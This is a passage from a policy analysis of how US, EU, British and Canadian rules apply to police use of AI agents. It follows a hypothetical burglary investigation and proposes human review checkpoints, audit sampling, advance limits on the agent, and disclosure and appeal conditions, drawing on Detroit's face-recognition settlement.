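When the department published the inventory in January 2026, the FBI had not completed the required safeguards for any of its nine high-impact systems in use. MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025* adds that other parts of the department were in a similar position, and that the department had withheld some information from the inventory. The department missed the April deadline and had still posted no update by August, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026). By then the FBI's chief AI officer counted 139 approved uses, compared with 50 in the inventory, and the Bureau said the others would appear in the next inventory. The gap may reflect growth rather than concealment, but the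 public can still learn of a new tool many months after investigators start using it.

Homeland Security had more than 50 high-impact uses. In January, FedScoop reported that the department was often exempting uses that M-25-21 presumes to be high-impact. It posted an update in July, three months after the deadline, and FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared the two versions:

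- ICE moved its license plate tool, in operation since September 2025, back to pilot status without giving a reason. It also deleted the entries on safeguards, which had all read "in-progress".
- Customs and Border Protection decided that a traveler identity tool was not high-impact after all, gave no justification, and erased safeguard entries it had already completed.
- The department did justify downgrading a visa database that uses face recognition. It described the database as an advanced search function whose outputs were not a principal basis for any decision.
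- The department upgraded a Transportation Security Administration screening tool to high-impact, but marked the appeal requirement as not applicable.

ICE's plate tool may still have safeguards, but outsiders cannot check because its entry was deleted. The visa database shows how an agency can use the "principal basis" test to exempt a search tool from the rules. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) concluded in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that Homeland Security and ICE had fallen short of even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

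Homeland Security's revised AI directive lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including a ban on improper large-scale surveillance (Wilkinson, 2026, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*). Tom Bowman, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy & Technology, objected that waivers need no independent review or public notice and have no end date. Waivers must be consistent with government-wide policy, so when the officer waives a safeguard required by the government-wide memo M-25-21, that memo's reporting and yearly review should still apply. They would not apply to a waiver of the surveillance ban, which comes from the department's own directive.

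Federal investigators may also keep an AI agent's trace only briefly. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* advises agencies that using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. Whether an output or audit trail is a record depends on how the agency uses it, for example, as a basis for a decision. Agencies may destroy "intermediary" records once they have created the next record. An agency could argue that nearly everything a six-step agent produces before its final draft is intermediary. Will (2026), in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*, reported that AI used for "personal convenience" falls outside the retention rules. The guidance does not cover disclosure in litigation, where separate duties apply, but those duties may come too late if the agency has already deleted the file.

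### California, Utah and Virginia

California's SB 524, in force since January 1, 2026, regulates police reports at state and local agencies that employ peace officers. Under *Penal Code section 13663*, a report written wholly or partly with AI must identify each program used and state prominently that AI helped write it. The officer who prepared the report must sign it. EFF's *Tell Governor Newsom*, which urged the governor to approve the bill, explains that the signature verifies that the officer has read the report and that its facts are correct.

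SB 524 also requires an audit trail that identifies who used the AI, who edited the text and which footage the software drew on, according to *SB 524 Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI Assisted Police Reports*, by the law firm LCW. LCW reads the law as requiring departments to keep every draft for as long as the final report, while EFF described a duty to keep the first draft. Either requirement would let a defense lawyer compare the software's text with the officer's, which Draft One did not allow in 2025.

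AWAttorneys' *SB 524* explains that the law applies when AI drafts a report's narrative from body or vehicle cameras or from an officer's dictation. The law does not cover how police found the suspect. The burglary agent drafts a warrant application from a neighbor's recording and several databases, so SB 524 probably does not apply to any of the agent's six steps.

Utah's law is less demanding but covers more documents. It took effect on May 7, 2025, according to AGORA's *Utah S.B. 180 (Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence)*. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires departments to have a policy on generative AI. Any police report "or other law enforcement record" made with generative AI must carry a disclaimer, and its author must certify that they reviewed it for accuracy. A draft warrant application could count as such a record.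 The detective would then have to certify the application, but she would not have to examine the plate reads behind it.

The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have extended the disclaimer to records made with other kinds of AI. The bill would also have required departments to post online which AI tools they use and which safety settings officers can switch off, except for administrative tools that do not materially affect investigations. The burglary suspect's lawyer could then have learned that the department used such an agent.

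Virginia came closer to enacting a right to a human decision with the Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 637* (2025), which took effect in July 2025. Under the Code of Virginia (2025), the responsible official must make every decision about pretrial detention, prosecution, sentencing, parole and several related matters, and no such decision may be made "without the involvement of a human decision-maker". The list does not include searches or arrests, so the law would first apply to the burglary case when a prosecutor considered charges or a magistrate considered bail. It does not define "involvement", so a nominal sign-off might be enough. Defendants can challenge an AI recommendation only in ways the law already permits, and the law does not require anyone to tell them that one was made.

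None of the three states' laws mentions AI agents or a series of automated steps, and no state is known to have enacted a law in 2026 that regulates agents in police investigations.

### The European Union

Police in the EU are subject to the Law Enforcement Directive, a 2016 data protection law that each country had to write into its own law by May 2018. Article 11 prohibits a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affects them. A country can authorize such decisions by law if it provides safeguards that include at least the right to have a human intervene.

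It is unclear whether an arrest that officers make on an agent's recommendation counts as a decision by machine alone, but it could under the reasoning in the SCHUFA ruling. Even then, the suspect might not find out in time, because Article 13 lets countries delay or withhold information to avoid obstructing an investigation.

Article 25 of the Directive, which is less well known, requires police systems to log each time someone collects, consults, combines or discloses personal data, whether or not a decision follows. The logs are mainly for supervisors, regulators and criminal courts to check that the processing was lawful, and suspects have no general right to read them.

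The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems as tools and treats several police uses as high-risk, including profiling people during an investigation, evaluating the reliability of evidence, and identifying people in a recording by their faces. A system that performs only a preparatory or narrow procedural task can fall outside this category, unless it profiles people.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that a person can understand their limits, guard against automation bias, override the output and stop the system. At least two competent people must separately verify a face match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can exempt police from this two-person requirement if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

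Article 26 requires police who use the system to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months. Police must also tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system, but this duty follows the Directive's rules and has the same exceptions. To search a recording for a known suspect's face, police need approval from a judge or an independent authority within 48 hours at the latest. They do not need approval for the initial identification of a potential suspect from facts directly linked to the offense, which is how the burglary agent uses face recognition. In either case, they may not make a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the match.

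If a decision relied on an AI system's output and significantly harmed someone, Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives that person the right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. EU or national law can restrict this right, and countries are likely to do so for some police work.

These rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment that year postponed the high-risk requirements, including Articles 14 and 26, to December 2, 2027. Systems that public authorities already use by then can have until August 2030 to comply, unless their design changes significantly. Article 86 is not in the postponed chapters, but it depends on their definition of a high-risk system, so it is doubtful that anyone can use it before December 2027.

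### Britain and Canada

Britain has loosened its rules on automated decisions by police and defined more clearly when they apply. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made these changes to the law on police data, and they took effect in February 2026. Previously, police could make a significant decision by machine alone only if a law required or authorized it. They can now do so more freely, but if the decision relies on sensitive data, such as a face match, they still need legal authority or the person's explicit consent.

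A decision counts as automated if it involved no "meaningful human involvement", so a nominal sign-off should not be enough to avoid the rules. The person must then receive information about the decision and be able to respond, contest it and get a human to intervene. Police can withhold all of this when necessary, for example to avoid prejudicing an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision, with meaningful human involvement, as soon as reasonably practicable. No rule in the United States guarantees this reconsideration to a suspect who cannot yet have notice.

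The same Act removed the requirement that police log their justification for consulting or disclosing personal data. They still have to log the time and, where possible, who did it, but a reviewer would most want to know the reason for an agent's search.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019 and last revised in 2025, binds federal institutions. It covers systems that make administrative decisions or related assessments about people, including systems that only assist an official. Before using a system, an institution must complete an algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire that assigns the project one of four impact levels.

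The system can decide without a person at the two lower levels, but the two upper levels require human involvement during the process and a final decision by a human. Duties to explain decisions, have outside experts review the system and publish information about it also increase with the level. The Directive cannot override laws that keep investigations confidential, and it does not bind city police. It was written mainly with services such as benefits and permits in mind, so it is unclear whether a lead in a criminal case is a "related assessment".

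### Decision, tool or process

| Rule | What the duty attaches to | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | A use of AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision | In force |
| California's SB 524 | A police report that AI helped draft | In force |
| Utah's 2025 law | A police record made with generative AI | In force |
| Virginia's 2025 law | A decision about detention, prosecution or punishment | In force |
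| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | A significant decision made solely by machine | In force through national laws |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | A high-risk tool | Postponed to December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A harmful decision based on a high-risk tool's output | Probably unusable until December 2027 |
| UK Act | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | In force |
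| Canada's Directive | A decision and the assessments related to it | In force |

Rules about decisions protect a person at the moment that matters most to him, but they treat every earlier step as preparation. Rules about tools apply earlier and can require a developer to test a face search, but even a well-tested face search can receive the wrong photograph from the previous step. Canada's rule comes closest to covering the whole process, because an institution assesses the project as well as the final decision, but it is also the least likely to apply to a burglary investigation.

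The gaps are easier to see in the burglary case. The table treats the case first as an FBI investigation, then as one by police in an EU country after the AI Act's high-risk rules apply.

| The agent's step | FBI under M-25-21 | Police in an EU country |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Takes in the plate and the still | No separate duty | Log of the data |
| 2. Chooses a sedan | Presumed high-impact if it tracks vehicles over time, but a single search may not | Logs, and high-risk duties if the search amounts to profiling |
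| 3. Picks a face | Presumed high-impact, unless the FBI shows the match is only a lead | Two people verify the match, unless the law drops the second |
| 4. Finds an address | Not a listed use | Logs, and high-risk duties if the search amounts to profiling |
| 5. Drafts the application | Not a listed use | No specific duty |
| 6. Recommends an arrest | High-impact, with human oversight and an appeal "when appropriate" | No arrest on the machine's decision alone, and an explanation afterwards unless the law restricts it |

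Either regime could cover more if the authorities treated the agent as a single system. In Europe, its developer would then have to make the whole run open to oversight, and the FBI would have to test the agent from the recording to the recommendation. But neither regime requires a person to check the agent's choice of sedan before the face search. Neither requires the draft at step 5 to mention the other sedans, though the ordinary rules against misleading a judge still apply.

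M-25-21 gives the owners of those other sedans no right to appeal, because no decision is made about them. In the EU, the owners could ask what data the police hold about them, and the police could refuse to answer if doing so would harm the investigation.

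## Applying the requirements to an agent's chain of steps

None of the laws in force settles at which points in an agent's run a person must intervene, so a police department that buys an agent has to decide. It can require approval of every step, require approval only before steps that affect someone, audit runs afterwards, or keep the agent out of some steps. Most departments would probably combine these options, though each fails in a different way.

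### Four ways to place a person in the chain

Requiring approval for every step makes a named person responsible for each choice, so someone would see the burglary agent's choice of sedan before the face search began. Coding agents such as Claude Code normally start out this way. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, lists step-by-step approval as the most closely supervised of four arrangements, but describes continuous oversight of everything agents do as impractical at scale. Reviewers are likely to develop approval fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues add that a person who approves a step mid-run has to judge it as an expert while keeping the agent's goal, plan and earlier actions in mind. Step-by-step approval also removes much of the reason for using an agent overnight, since the burglary run would stop at step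 1 until the detective woke up.

Placing checkpoints only before steps that affect a person saves the reviewer's attention for the decisions that can do the most harm. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), guidance from cybersecurity agencies in five countries, recommends something similar. CyberScoop reported that, under the guidance, a person must approve high-impact actions, and the system's designers, not the agent, decide which actions those are. TechInformed adds that the same applies to actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting critical records. Because the guidance is about computer security, police would need their own list of actions. That list should include adding a plate to a hotlist, sharing a name with another agency, questioning someone, applying for a warrant and making an arrest. The weakness of this approach is that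 the reviewer sees only one name and a fluent case for it, after the face and the address have seemed to confirm the choice of car.

Auditing an agent's work afterwards lets it run at full speed and can expose patterns that nobody would notice in a single case. In one of IMDA's case studies, an agent at Dayos, a Singapore company, handles requests for IT help. It closes about 60% of them, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer examines a sample every two weeks. This works because a wrong password reset is easy to undo. But a person wrongly arrested could spend two weeks in jail before such an audit found the mistake.

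A ban makes sense for steps that nobody can review well enough, or that people think a machine should not take at all. Dayos, for example, keeps its agent away from security changes. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) describes a British workshop that provides the best evidence of where people would draw the line in policing. Fifteen police participants, 11 community representatives and four academics discussed 13 uses of AI in small groups. All four groups that rated tools for predicting who will reoffend called the risk unacceptable. Three of five groups said the same about AI advice on whether to continue an investigation. But the groups that rated live face recognition would allow it under strict conditions, such as limiting it to serious crimes, and most would allow AI to summarize incident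 reports. The groups were more comfortable with tools that gave officers information than with tools that might replace their judgment. The organizers recruited mainly through a police program on racial disparities, so the results do not represent the public or the police as a whole.

For the burglary agent, that line would probably fall before step 6, so the agent could collect records but not recommend an arrest. Such a ban is easy to evade, because a file with one man's name at the top is a recommendation even if it never uses the word "arrest". To make the ban effective, a department would have to make the agent return every candidate it could not rule out.

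### 200 outputs and one reviewer

The choice between the first two designs is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a department's agent completes 40 runs overnight with an average of five outputs each, and that one officer has an eight-hour shift to review them. If she has to approve every output:

480 minutes ÷ 200 outputs = 2.4 minutes each

Suppose 10 of the runs end in a request that would affect someone, such as a warrant application. If she reviews only those requests:

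480 minutes ÷ 10 requests = 48 minutes each

A reviewer who has 2.4 minutes for each checkpoint can read a summary but can't open the license plate reads behind it. If she has 48 minutes for the whole run, she can go back through it and spend 9.6 minutes on each of its five outputs, four times as long as she had for each checkpoint. Removing 190 checkpoints has therefore improved the department's review of those runs. Adding checkpoints without adding reviewers has the opposite effect, because every approval takes time from the others and a long series of harmless requests gives her reason to expect that the next one is harmless too.

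These figures measure how much time she has, but not how well she uses it. Nobody looks at the other 30 runs, which contain 150 outputs. In those runs, the agent may have dropped the real burglar as a suspect, or left a file on an innocent driver that a later run could treat as established fact.

Audits can recover some of this. If the officer spent an hour a day examining two of the 30 runs, she would still have 42 minutes for each request. Over 20 working days she would examine 40 of 600 runs. She would almost certainly see a fault that affects one run in ten, since the chance of missing it is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. She would have only about an 18% chance of seeing a fault that affects one run in 200. Daily samples can therefore catch common faults, but finding rare ones would take a larger audit or a suspect who can challenge the result.

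### Limits set before the agent starts

A department can also narrow what the agent may do, so that there is less to review. Baum and colleagues propose that the person in charge write down the agent's rules, priorities and conditions for stopping, then inspect what happened and revise the limits after each run. They compare this with delegation at work, where a manager can give an experienced employee loose instructions because they share an understanding of the job from training and conversation. An agent has no such background, so someone has to spell out what a detective would take for granted.

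IMDA's framework recommends giving an agent the least access it needs, and no wider permissions than the person it works for. It also favors controls that block a tool outright over instructions not to use it. In one of its examples, agents at a private bank owned by OCBC read customers' financial documents and draft a memo on where the customers' wealth came from. Each agent has a narrow task. Staff check the results partway through the chain, after the agents have assessed the documents, and also approve the final memo.

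For the burglary case, a department might set these limits:

1. The agent may search plate reads only within two miles of the house and two hours of the burglary.
2. It may run a face search only after a person has approved the still, and only for offenses on a published list.
3. It may look up an address only for someone whom earlier findings connect to the scene.
4. It must stop and ask if more than one vehicle fits, or if two findings conflict.
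5. It may not add plates to hotlists, alert officers or send anything to a judge.

The fourth limit would have stopped the agent at step 2, because several gray sedans matched the partial plate. The detective would then arrive to find an unfinished investigation. The department could instead let the agent investigate every matching sedan and report what it found about each. She would have the full comparison by morning, but the agent would have looked into several innocent people's lives to produce it. Stopping seems better in a burglary case, though most people would accept the wider search in a kidnapping.

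Baum and colleagues say that advance limits can fail when people write them, when people translate them into software, when the agent has to comply, and when people have to inspect the results. For example, a two-mile radius might exclude the only camera on the burglar's route. The limits also control only what the agent looks at, so it could obey all five and still reason badly and choose the wrong car.

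### The *Mathews* factors at each step

The *Mathews* test can help decide which safeguards are worth the burden they impose, but a suspect could rarely use it to demand them. Most of the agent's steps deprive nobody of liberty or property. In *Medina v. California* (1992), the US Supreme Court also declined to apply *Mathews* to the procedural rules of state criminal cases. It asked instead whether a rule offends a deeply rooted principle of justice, which is much harder to show.

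The table uses the test's factors anyway. The costs are rough guesses. The last column distinguishes what the Constitution already requires, what would extend it, and what is simply good policy.

| Step | Interest at stake | Likely error | Safeguard | Cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Takes in the plate and the still | Privacy of people in the recording | A misread character or a poor frame | A person compares both with the recording | Minutes | Policy |
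| 2. Chooses a sedan | The driver's privacy, and her liberty if police stop the car | The wrong car of several that fit | The detective sees every match and records her own choice | About 20 minutes | Policy; constitutional law if police stop the car |
| 3. Picks a face | The man's interest in not becoming a suspect | A lookalike, especially if the burglar is not in the database | A trained examiner compares the faces without knowing the agent's choice | Up to an hour | Policy; disclosing the search after a charge extends federal law |
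| 4. Finds an address | Privacy of everyone who lives there | An outdated record | A current record from a separate source | Minutes to hours | Policy |
| 5. Drafts the application | Privacy of the home | Missing facts, such as the other sedans | An officer compares the draft with the trace and lists the alternatives | About half an hour | Constitutional law bars reckless falsehoods; routine disclosure extends it |
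| 6. Recommends an arrest | Physical liberty | Earlier errors that seem to confirm each other | Independent evidence, and an officer who can refuse | Hours or days | Constitutional law requires probable cause; the safeguard extends it |

Although the private interest is slight at step 1 and very strong at step 6, the second *Mathews* factor favors some early safeguards, because some errors are far easier to catch early. At step 2 the detective can compare several cars side by side, but by step 6 she has to doubt a whole account of events before she reconsiders which car it was.

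A check at step 2 also seems to take little staff time for what it prevents. Suppose the agent picks the wrong sedan in 5 of 100 runs, and a 20-minute check of each run catches half of those errors. The checks would take about 33 hours and catch 2.5 errors, or about 13 hours per error. If only one in five of those errors would have led to a wrongful arrest, the department would spend about 67 hours to prevent each arrest. Angela Lipps spent more than five months in jail. *Mathews* provides no formula for weighing staff time against jail time, but a department would struggle to argue that this check is too burdensome.

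Existing law already provides some protection at step 5. Under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), a defendant can challenge a warrant if an officer knowingly or recklessly included a false statement that was necessary to probable cause. Lower courts generally apply the same rule to misleading omissions. But an officer who never opened the trace may not know about the other sedans, so a court might find her careless rather than reckless. Requiring every application to name the agent and list the alternatives would close this gap and would add a paragraph to each one.

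A department that requires independent corroboration at step 6 goes further beyond current law in protecting people. Under the Fourth Amendment, courts decide whether there is probable cause by looking at all the circumstances, and do not require evidence from more than one source.

### Detroit's rules after Robert Williams

Detroit has adopted that safeguard for face recognition. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a store. A face search had matched a still from the store's security video to an old driver's license photo of him. A security contractor who had seen the video but not the theft had then picked him from a photo lineup. Williams sued, alleging that the detective had misled the magistrate by omitting facts from the warrant application (ACLU, *Williams v. City of Detroit*). The city agreed to pay him $300,000 and change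 its rules (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*).

The new rules for Detroit police are attached to the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024), and the court can enforce the settlement until June 2028. Police may not arrest someone or seek an arrest warrant based on a face match alone, or on a face match plus a lineup identification, without additional independent and reliable evidence. They also may not put someone in a photo lineup just because of a face match, since a witness may pick the lookalike for the same reason the software did. Only people who saw the suspect in person may view a lineup, and the officer who runs it must not know who the suspect is.

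The rules also control the search itself:

- Examiners must reject a request if the image is unsuitable or the crime is not on a short list of serious offenses.
- Two examiners and a supervisor must approve each lead, and two commanding officers must approve any arrest or warrant request that follows.
- A report on the search must accompany the warrant request. It has to include the original image, any edits, and the number of other photographs of the same person in the database.
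- Prosecutors must receive the report in every charged case in which police used face recognition at any stage.

The number of other photographs of a person in the database can help a judge assess a match. If the database held six pictures of a man and the software matched only the oldest, the judge would have a reason to doubt the match.

Detroit also had to audit arrests and warrants that followed facial recognition searches between 2017 and 2023, and to notify prosecutors of any that lacked independent evidence. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) reports that the settlement requires police and prosecutors to tell defense lawyers about the technology when they use it as evidence.

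The requirement for other evidence is probably more important than the signatures, because three people can correctly agree that two faces look alike without learning where the suspect was on the day of the crime. The department told Michigan Public that it had introduced three independent sign-offs after Williams's arrest. Yet in February 2023 its officers arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after a face match and a photo lineup. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

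In the burglary case, Detroit's rules might not allow the face search. They allow one for a home break-in only if the burglar was armed or someone else was lawfully inside, so the examiners would have to refuse if the burglar was unarmed and the house was empty. But the rules would not affect the agent's plate search or address lookup. They also count "establishment of a timeline" as a possible source of other evidence, and an agent could build a timeline from the movements of the wrong sedan. A department that copied Detroit's rules for agents would have to say that evidence is independent only if it would remain valid even with the agent's earlier findings proven wrong.

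### The Council on Criminal Justice framework

*Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026), from the Council on Criminal Justice, a US think tank, offers a broader model that agencies can use voluntarily. The task force that produced it was chaired by a former chief justice of Texas and included members from police leadership, civil rights groups and the technology field, as well as people who have been in prison.

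An agency first screens a system for prohibited uses, including making autonomous decisions about liberty without the possibility of substantial human review and impairing a person's ability to contest a decision. If the system does either, the agency has to fix the problem or give up the system. The agency then rates the system's risk. Any system that influences a stop, search or arrest is likely to count as a substantial risk. This standard covers more systems than the "principal basis" test for US federal agencies, because an agent's choice of sedan influences an arrest even if it is not the principal basis for one.

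The agency also rates the likely benefit, and the framework advises against systems that combine substantial risk with little proven benefit. Without independent figures on how often investigative agents name the wrong person, a strict reader would put the burglary agent in that group today. If an agency goes ahead, people should be able to challenge decisions that AI influenced, learn how the agency used AI in their case, and present new information. Experts independent of both the vendor and the agency should test the system, and the agency should reassess it every year.

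The framework's definition of meaningful oversight covers information, time, training, authority, documentation and accountability, but not independence. Under the framework, operators need to give a reason only when they override the system, which makes agreeing with it easier. CSG's plan for Michigan would have had the same effect. Departments could correct this by asking operators for a short reason whether they agree or override.

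### Objections

Delay can harm victims. A burglar may break into another house while a detective checks a vehicle match, and a small department may have nobody on duty at night to approve the agent's steps. These are good reasons not to require approval for every step, but they are weaker reasons to skip a review of an hour or so before an arrest, because the agent has already saved much more time than that. When someone is in immediate danger, police can act on an unchecked lead to find the victim and review the run afterwards, though they still need probable cause to arrest a suspect. Arresting the wrong person also causes delay, since it gives police a reason to stop looking for the right one. MITRE's *AI for Law Enforcement* (2025) recommends adopting AI incrementally, and departments could begin with searches whose errors are easy to undo.

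Suppression hearings let a defendant challenge bad police work only if he has been charged, has not pleaded guilty, knows about the agent, and wants to keep evidence out. Williams, like Lipps, had nothing for a court to exclude. A *Franks* hearing is even harder to get, because the defendant must first make a substantial showing that the officer lied or was reckless. He might be able to do that with the trace. Defendants therefore need disclosure rules to use these hearings, though some prosecutors might see the hearings as a substitute for those rules.

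A more difficult objection is that human investigators also chain guesses together. The detective in *Albright* went through three members of one family before settling on Kevin. Nobody requires detectives to record every name they considered and dropped, so it may seem unfair to require this of an agent. Andrew Guthrie Ferguson sees a difference in the order of work. "We've never started with an answer and made people work backwards," he says in Stateline's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind*, warning that an agent will name a suspect and leave police to check the answer.

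Courts have already dealt with accusations that came before any investigation. In *Gates*, an anonymous letter named a couple, and the Supreme Court required police to corroborate it. Courts could treat an agent's recommendation in much the same way, as an accusation from a source whose reliability nobody has yet established. The better reasons for stricter rules are that one agent can complete 40 runs in a night and that its record costs little to keep. Where a safeguard would cost just as little for human work, such as requiring independent evidence before an arrest on a face match, it should apply to both agents and people, as Detroit's rule does.

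Finally, police may start using agents before there are rules for them. The National Policing Institute argues that police are adopting AI, including agents, without preparing for it. Officers can also use general-purpose agents that their department never bought for police work, so no purchase triggers a review. The Council on Criminal Justice advises agencies to adopt a staff policy for such tools. Policing organizations can publish principles quickly, but a suspect cannot enforce them. The Future Policing Institute published its own so that the profession would have an ethical foundation before courts, advocates or legislators wrote the rules, according to HSToday's *Future Policing Institute Releases Guiding Principles for AI in Law Enforcement*.

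The objection is strongest against rules that name a technology. Detroit's directive on face recognition would not cover an agent that identified people by the way they walk. A rule about arrests, searches and stops still applies when the software changes. Departments can also plan for their own mistaken choices. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) recommends that agencies build in an "off-ramp", a way to stop using a system if people turn out to be unable to contest its decisions.

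### Five conditions for using the agent's work

The requirements that survive these objections fall at different points in the burglary case. Only parts of them are constitutional law today.

1. Trace, from step 1 onward. Police may not start a run unless the system saves the full trace, and they must keep it until the case and any appeal are over. A person must approve any earlier deletion. This is policy, except where a statute or court order already requires police to keep the records.
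2. Independent corroboration, before police act on step 2, 5 or 6. If they want to stop the sedan, an officer must first compare the plate and the car with the record behind the alert, and have reasonable suspicion. Before they apply for a warrant or make an arrest, they need evidence connecting the man or the address to the burglary that would still stand if the agent had chosen the wrong car or face. The Constitution requires reasonable suspicion and probable cause, and the demand for independence extends it.
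3. Review, after step 6 and before anything goes to a judge or an arrest team. An officer who can refuse must open the evidence behind each earlier step, including the results the agent dropped, and record a reason for her decision. This is mostly policy, though an officer who swears to an application must not be reckless about whether it is true.
4. Notice, first to the judge with the draft from step 5, and then to the suspect at his first court appearance, before any plea. Both should learn what the agent did and which alternatives it found, though a judge may delay the suspect's notice. If police keep a file on someone they never charge, his notice is due when the case closes. All of this extends current law or depends on policy.
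5. Appeal, once police have acted on step 6 or kept a file. The man must be able to reach an official who can reopen steps 2 to 4, correct the record, and send the correction to every agency that received the original. An arrested person has a constitutional right to prompt judicial review of probable cause if police had no warrant, but no general right to have the underlying record corrected. That gap is how Michigan came to cut off Walter Barry's food assistance a second time.
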